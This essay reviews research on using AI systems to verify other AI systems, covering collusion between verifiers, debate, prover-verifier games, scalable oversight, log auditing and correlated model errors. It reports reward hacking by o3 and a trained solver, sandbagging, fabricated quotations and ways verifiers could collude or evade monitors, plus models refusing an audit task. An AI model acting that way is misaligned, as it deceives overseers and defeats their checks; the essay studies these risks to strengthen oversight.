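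In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch only if she took money, and for reporting no mismatch only if she didn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his pay unless he counts the money.

Suppose counting costs Bob effort worth $1 and Ann takes money on 5% of nights. She pays $20 for a correct report of a mismatch and about $1.05 for a correct report that the till is right. If Bob never counts and always gives the same answer, he earns $1 a night on average, whichever answer he chooses. If he counts, he earns $2 on average, which also leaves him $1 after the effort, so slightly higher payments would make counting worthwhile. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, she would have to pay $100 for catching it. She can make planted violations as rare as she likes only if she can pay as much as that requires.

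Rahman gives many real examples. Airport security agencies project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the work. An overseer can test an AI reviewer the same way by slipping code changes with known bugs into its queue.

One part of Ann's contract does not carry over to reviewing AI-written code. If a waiter steals on a night when she took nothing, Bob loses his pay for correctly reporting the mismatch. This never happens in Rahman's equilibrium, because no waiter steals, but AI-written code contains plenty of genuine bugs. The overseer should therefore score the reviewer only on changes already known to be buggy or correct.

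Planting flaws can deter a verifier from hiding real ones if it can't tell which are planted. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes contain a real flaw, and the subject system and verifier together gain 100 for each one that passes. If the overseer plants eight more flaws and imposes a penalty of 400 for each planted flaw that passes, then accepting all 38 earns the pair 3,000 but incurs 3,200 in penalties.

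However, the subject system may be able to tell the verifier which flaws are its own, for instance by marking them with an unusual variable name. The verifier could then report every planted flaw, pass every marked one and keep a perfect record. Rahman acknowledges that the contracts are vulnerable to collusion. A modified payment scheme stops the worker from volunteering the answer to the monitor, but with only one worker, nothing can stop the monitor from buying it.

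*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a supervisor who agrees to hide what an investigation finds and one who agrees in advance not to investigate. Planted violations reliably expose a verifier that has stopped looking, because it misses them along with the genuine ones. If a verifier does report the planted violations, that is much weaker evidence that it isn't hiding other things it finds.

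### When both parties are AI systems

In Tirole's model, the supervisor doesn't care whether the agent passes, so the agent has to bribe it to collude. An AI verifier may collude without a bribe. If a developer trained it on the same data as the subject system, or both run on the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the two may favour the same outcomes, which would leave no bribe to negotiate or trace.

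The verifier may not represent what it is doing as collusion. The models in *Self-Attribution Bias* that judged their own patches leniently had not agreed with anyone to do so. Idowu and colleagues point out that offers of immunity assume a colluder who knows about the collusion and can choose to report it. A system that has only picked up a habit in training doesn't know of any collusion to report.

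Penalties may not work either. People fear fines and prison because of what they want from the rest of their lives. A model may not care whether it is switched off, in which case *L* is zero and the penalty won't deter it, however likely detection is. Detection is still valuable because it lets the overseer remove the model.

Developers can penalize collusion during training, and Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing programs that colluded less as their designers raised the penalty. But this training may teach a system to hide collusion instead of avoiding it. Developers can also copy a model that has a bad record, alter it slightly and release it under a new name, which makes a penalty attached to the old name ineffective.

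Separate systems may also coordinate without communicating. Two strangers who must meet in a city but cannot arrange a place beforehand might both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point. Idowu and colleagues argue that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to choose the same focal point.

The scheme with two supervisors has a further problem if they are exact copies. Honesty is the better choice in the table above because each supervisor treats the other's choice as fixed. If a model is certain that its copy will decide as it does, then either both report honestly and get 0 or both lie and get 50, so lying looks better. The overseer could reward each copy with more than 50 for every honest report, but those rewards would exceed what the false pass was worth. Current models may not reason this way,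 but developers have no established method for ensuring that future ones don't.

### What developers can do that employers cannot

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case against assuming that AI systems will collude. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can safely get answers from highly capable systems they don't trust by having other such systems check them. The argument also appears in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

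According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed even if some members refuse. Developers choose these conditions and can make collusion harder by using many different systems with conflicting tasks, narrow communication channels and one-off decisions, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. They often have other reasons to do so. For example, a mixture of models gives a wider range of proposals, and critics with different training find more errors.

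This control makes some of the economists' remedies more practical. A developer can start a fresh copy of a verifier for every case, so that it has no past dealings to build on, whereas a company can't erase its auditors' memories. The developer also decides whether to tell a verifier that another has already examined the case, as Kofman and Lawarrée's cheaper scheme requires.

Developers can also test an AI verifier much more thoroughly than a human auditor. A developer can show the verifier the same patch a thousand times, changing only the name of the supposed author. If the verdict depends on the name, the verifier is biased, and the developer can retrain or replace it everywhere at once. This test wouldn't work on a human auditor, who would remember the patch. But a capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

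Drexler's argument shows that collusion can be avoided in some arrangements, which is enough to answer those who dismiss the whole approach. It doesn't show that any particular arrangement is safe. Systems with conflicting tasks may still share some interests. For example, a proposer and a critic with exactly opposite scores, as in zero-sum debate, can both gain if the overseer loses the ability to retrain them. This matters only if the systems have aims beyond their scores, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

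Diversity is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A few companies make the most capable models and train them on much of the same text, so ten verifiers with different names may not give ten independent chances of an honest report.

Drexler had in mind systems that answer separate questions. A coding agent, by contrast, works for hours in files that other agents also read and edit, so the agents interact repeatedly and share a channel. The overseer can strip out comments or limit communication between agents, but can't close the channel completely, because the verifier has to read what the subject system wrote. Idowu and colleagues add that agents may signal through the timing or order of their actions, and that restricting communication also hinders legitimate cooperation.

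For the AI reviewers that developers use now, a secret agreement is a less immediate concern than leniency that the verifier and the system it checks both learned in training. Isolating the two systems does not prevent this leniency, because it doesn't depend on communication. Choosing a verifier with different training may help, as may testing it on the subject system's own faults. If both systems pass the same bad change, the overseer may never learn whether they colluded or shared a blind spot. The overseer would need to know this to punish collusion, but can replace the verifier without knowing.

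## Experiments: how well AI verifiers and AI-assisted judges perform

To measure how often a verifier is right, researchers need cases where they know the answer and the verifier doesn't. They create this gap by hiding evidence from the verifier, giving the job to a weaker model, or limiting how long a person has to check. They compare the verifier's accuracy with a baseline, such as the same verifier answering without help.

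Another common baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it and the judge may ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position. For example, a developer who reads a coding agent's explanation of its own patch hears no opposing argument.

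### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for different answers. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 trained judges.

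| Help the judge received | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right about 92% of the time, so debate closed well over half of the gap. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing, the AI judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This supports the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

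*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. Debate again beat consultancy on these tasks, and it helped every judge except the weakest do better than it did alone. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy on those tasks but improved little or not at all on the judge answering alone. Much of the gain in Khan's experiment therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked, rather than from better reasoning about evidence it had.

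Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore examined cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. An overseer who worries more about accepting wrong answers than about delays should usually prefer debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern when AI judges assessed claims about Covid and climate. A single consultant helped the judges more than debate did when the consultant was right, but did more harm when it was wrong.

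### When a critic helps

A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tries to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The test covered 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

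Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, compared with hearing only from the proposer, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. A second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

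Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Without a critic, one judge, the open model gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, so adding a link to a verification chain can weaken the link after it.

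Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Adding a single critique to a code-review pipeline therefore takes little extra work. But five pairings are too few to support a general rule, and the three successful pairings also involved the most capable models.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments, using questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the questions. In the main debate experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

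Debate left these judges only modestly more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Khan's human judges reached 88%, but they had the help of verified quotations, training and longer debates. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining the judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence. Keeping only the most confident individual judgements gave 75% accuracy but discarded nearly three-quarters of all the individual judgements. An overseer could use debate in this way to decide some cases and send the rest elsewhere.

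The same debates affected different AI judges very differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results with one judge are therefore poor evidence of how another will perform.

### Training a system against its judge

All of these experiments used models without training them further. Training the subject system to win the judge's approval is a more demanding test, because it gives the system many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. Learning to score well without doing the task well is called reward hacking.

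In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution and did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When the solver trained alone against the judge, its rewards kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

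The researchers then added a critic that earned rewards by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The critic and solver shared weights and trained together. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. In real use nobody would have the correct answers, so nobody would know to stop training when accuracy began to fall.

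The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think players will hack the judge by default unless designers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic often fabricated quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The accuracy gains are real, but they came from a carefully balanced game and don't show that the critic learned to be honest.

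### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a system to produce work that is easier to check, instead of giving the judge an opponent's help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One large model, the prover, played two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and as a sneaky prover, for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, the prover trained against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeated.

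A comparison prover, trained only to get the right answer, became highly accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. In the two-role game, the helpful prover's accuracy also improved, but its solutions stayed about as easy to check as at the start.

Training the prover to be checkable lowered its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the checkable prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Training also made the sneaky prover's errors subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues caution that this part of their study may have had design flaws.

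The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, but they could test only particular attacks. After the first round, none of these attacks defeated a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. That is much better evidence of soundness than a good score on ordinary mistakes, but unlike a proof about a small checker, it can't rule out attacks that nobody tried.

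Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by having one model, the solver, answer the problem and another, the translator, keep the answer but rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. In their test with smaller models, the solver alone got 57.0% of answers right, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and a single prover trained in roughly Kirchner's way 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, which matters if the overseer wants to know what the solver was trying to do, but not if they only need to check the answer.

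### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

If each system can oversee one slightly stronger than itself, people might be able to oversee very capable systems through a series of small steps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely this is to work. They had language models play four games in which a verifier tries to stop or expose a subject system.

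They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess that converts differences in rating into chances of winning. If the verifier's rating is *V* and the subject system's is *S*, the verifier wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *V*)/400))

Each model received two ratings for each game, one as verifier and one as subject system, based on its results against all the other models. If the verifier and the subject system have equal ratings, each wins half the time. If the subject system is 400 points ahead, the verifier wins one time in eleven.

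Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They theorize that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. In the oversight games, they mostly worked with the straight-line part.

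| Game | What the verifier must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret enemy | Both roles improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer tries to flag a program with a hidden fault | Both roles improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
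| Wargame | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI's side stays about the same | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is a gap in general ability. A model 400 points ahead on Chatbot Arena would win about 91% of comparisons. The success rates already assume that the overseer chooses the best number of intermediate steps, and they generally fall as the gap grows.

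Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked at random would be right half the time, so Debate is not as safe as it looks next to the other games. In the backdoor game, an attacker won only if its altered program passed the original tests, gave a wrong output on a chosen input and escaped the reviewer's notice. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. The steep rise in win rate therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

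### The best number of steps

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, so the chances of success multiply, as they do for independent links in a verification chain. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. Suppose both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, the verifier has a 400-point advantage over a subject system of equal ability, and the goal is to oversee a system 800 points above the first verifier. In a single step, the subject system is 400 points ahead in the oversight game, and the verifier has a 9% chance of winning. Two steps give a 25% chance of overall success and eight give 27%. Even the best number of steps, four, gives only 33%.

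If the verifier has no advantage at equal ability, intermediate steps only add opportunities to fail. In the same example, one step would succeed 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. Nesting can therefore only extend an advantage that the verifier already has. The better designs are games that favour the verifier from the start and in which greater ability helps the verifier more than the subject system.

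The percentages are better for comparing games than for predicting whether real oversight would work. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound. The calculation also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins, but finding a backdoor in a program does not make the model that wrote it a reliable reviewer. The systems being overseen were also told to play a deceptive role, and pretending to escape in a written wargame is very different from escaping.

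### Auditing the logs of AI agents

Many overseers have the more immediate task of finding misbehaviour in records of what AI agents have already done. Hall and Thompson (2026) ran a pilot study of this task, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, on logs collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The logs show AI agents working on METR's test tasks, and human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. METR published its own results with AI auditors in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of those auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

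The auditors looked mainly for two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. In one log of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a contest problem. It found it could alter the function that scored its work, and changed the function to give every submission full marks. The model described this plan openly in its written reasoning, and every auditor caught the hack. In sandbagging, a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR had typically produced these cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing the instruction from the model's recorded reasoning.

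An auditor can catch more misbehaviour if it also raises more false alarms, so Hall and Thompson compared auditors at the same false-positive rate. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where an overseer must catch nearly every case. Suppose a company audits 10,000 logs, 100 of which contain sandbagging. The AI auditor flags 80 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. Staff must read 575 logs to find 80 real cases, and the other 20 cases go unnoticed. Catching more of the cases would produce more false alarms.

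Those errors matter less for an estimate, because the company can correct for them. If *m* is the share of logs that contain misbehaviour, then:

share flagged = 0.80 × *m* + 0.05 × (1 − *m*)

The auditor flagged 5.75% of the logs, and correcting for its error rates gives the right answer, that 1% contained sandbagging. This works only if the company knows those error rates precisely. If the real false-positive rate on its own logs were 6%, the company would estimate that 2.3% contained sandbagging, more than twice the true figure. The same mistake would matter little if misbehaviour were common, turning a true 20% into an estimate of 21%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore safest for common misbehaviour. For rare misbehaviour, the company should also have people check a sample of the flagged logs.

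The labels may also be incomplete. If human reviewers overlooked some misbehaviour, an auditor that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the logs with the prompt METR had used, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked.

### What a reasoning trace shows

An auditor's task is much easier when an agent writes down its plan, as o3 did. Many models write a reasoning trace, a sequence of steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, given the trace or the answer, can detect it in new cases more accurately than a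 simple baseline can.

A trace could be faithful but too technical for the monitor to assess, or it could leave out the real reason for an answer and still contain enough clues for the monitor to spot a problem. An overseer therefore needs evidence about both whether the trace is faithful and whether the monitor can use it to spot problems.

In one of two studies by Li and colleagues, three open models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers examined the internal activity of one model, DeepSeek-14B, and found a pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in between 5 and 11. This is weak evidence that the model's written reasoning reflects what it computes, because a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in twenty.

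They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to rate each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They gave the right rating to only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while rating every analysis correct would have been right for 53%. Across all three models, they recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required quoted evidence for each claim, the jury became too strict and rated almost nothing correct.

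The task was hard but feasible. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human ratings, and much better than the jury did. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program copy too much data. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy text all stop at the same null character.

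The other study gave models factual questions with a hint that an authority favoured a certain answer. A monitor that read the models' reasoning traces correctly identified when the hint had changed the answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the traces helped. Anyone who proposes monitoring through reasoning traces should therefore also run the same monitor without them. Seven methods of examining the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so it remains unclear whether the traces were faithful.

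The jury failed while Hall and Thompson's auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, but the two tasks required different skills. When an agent rewrites its own scoring function, auditors can see the action and often a stated intention. To judge a security analysis, a verifier has to work out whether a technical argument is valid. A verifier's performance on one of these tasks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other.

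### Subject systems that try to mislead

Few of these experiments included a subject system that was trying to mislead the verifier for reasons of its own. Khan's debaters were built from models trained to be honest, and they argued for false answers because the experiment assigned them those answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, but training for the judge's approval soon overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test. A system with a lasting aim of its own might not give up that aim so easily.

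*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed, under certain conditions. A second team could question the models, examine their internal activity or train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Tests that relied only on the models' outputs failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Examining the models' internal activity showed more promise.

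This result limits how far the 80% detection rate in Hall and Thompson's pilot applies. Their auditors read logs of a model sabotaging a task as instructed, whereas Taylor's second team faced models trained to hide their ability. An overseer who expects this second kind of sandbagging should not rely on the 80% rate.

Anthropic has reported a more encouraging result from 2026. A person working with an AI auditing agent examined five models, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Anthropic concludes that its audits would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. The test provides less evidence about a model that hides its aims well. The sample is also very small, so an auditor that missed a third of all saboteurs would still have about a 30% chance of catching all three.

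## Experiments: whether separate verifiers fail or collude together

An overseer who can't rely on one verifier may add another. The second helps less if it fails on the same cases as the first, and it may not help at all if the two share an interest in letting faults through. Researchers measured both problems in people before measuring them in AI models.

### Twenty-seven programs written to one specification

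In the 1980s, some safety-critical systems used N-version programming, which means running two or more programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two such programs and disconnected if their outputs differed. With three or more, a system can take the majority's answer. Engineers usually justified the method by assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

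Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

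Knight and Leveson ran the students' 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

However, the failures overlapped. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, at least three failed on 704, and eight failed on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

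Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but sometimes a different one after rounding. Other joint failures came from different mistakes, in different parts of the programs, that the same inputs triggered. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

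Voting was still worthwhile. According to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average group of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Independence would have predicted about one, because the 126 joint failures expected across the 351 pairs of the 27 programs come to about 0.36 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs. Assuming independence would therefore have correctly predicted a large improvement, but underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

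The reply responded to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students, who had attacked the experiment. They described the work of the students in the experiment as casual and poorly tested, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

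Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They added that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, since different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, whose developers used a method closely related to the critics' own. A team that included one of the critics analysed those programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

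The critics more reasonably objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs produce the same wrong output. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the system at least reveals that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has still failed. The objection is even weaker for verifiers, because a verifier only accepts or rejects. Two verifiers that overlook different faults in the same bad system therefore return the same wrong verdict.

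Independence is also hardest to establish where it matters most, in software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for such software. To measure joint failures that happen once in a billion runs, a tester would need billions of runs. Interest in N-version programming has nevertheless revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

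### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Unlike the student programmers, who gained nothing by failing together, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gained by passing plants that broke the rules, because each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the state's regulator and 473 plants. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. These plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

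Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which honest measurement errors would not explain. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from finding better auditors.

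Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is unusual evidence that fixing a verifier can improve what it verifies, though the improvement depends on the regulator being willing to act on honest reports.

Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain from a false pass, and the repeat measurements made detection more likely. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed because the researchers introduced most of them together. The engineers doing the rechecks could also put an instrument in the same chimney instead of relying on another auditor's opinion, an advantage that few AI overseers have.

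### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey which found that some British business leaders now use one AI system to fact-check another, and that 56% of leaders said they had relied on faulty AI output for an important decision. A second model would offer little protection if it tends to make the same errors as the first.

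In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to examine how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
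| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company tended to agree more in their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An overseer who buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

The baseline in the last column of the table is easy to exceed. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree more often than random guessing predicts. A shared mistake still harms the overseer, whatever caused it.

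Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are right. It is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would pick the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong one 1% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree on 65% of the questions, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.3. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so that a near-tie doesn't count as a firm disagreement.

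Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others to thousands of difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models resemble good judges more, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

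Shared mistakes could explain this without any loyalty between models. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model, most often from models that tend to make the same mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of judge and model. A single false acceptance rate for a verifier can hide large differences between the systems it checks.

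Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models that are now old, and this correlation may not hold for newer ones. If it does, AI verifiers will become less independent as overseers come to depend on them more.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) suggests a less alarming interpretation, that models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them. Across nearly 28,000 questions, the median similarity between models was about 0.50 before accounting for the difficulty of each question, and the remaining correlation afterwards was about zero. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the rise in similarity with capability, but that is a different question from why models agree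 in the first place.

However, Zinner's adjustment would count a false belief common to every model as a hard question, because methods of this kind infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. Shared errors caused by difficulty are as dangerous for an overseer as those with any other cause, as the 27 programs showed. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because changing suppliers won't help with cases that are hard for every supplier's model.

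Bad input can also make models fail together. In a follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), eight AI services tried to repair corrupted records. When all eight received the same corrupted version of a record instead of separately chosen ones, their average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The result did not meet the study's own standard for confirming the effect, so the evidence is only suggestive.

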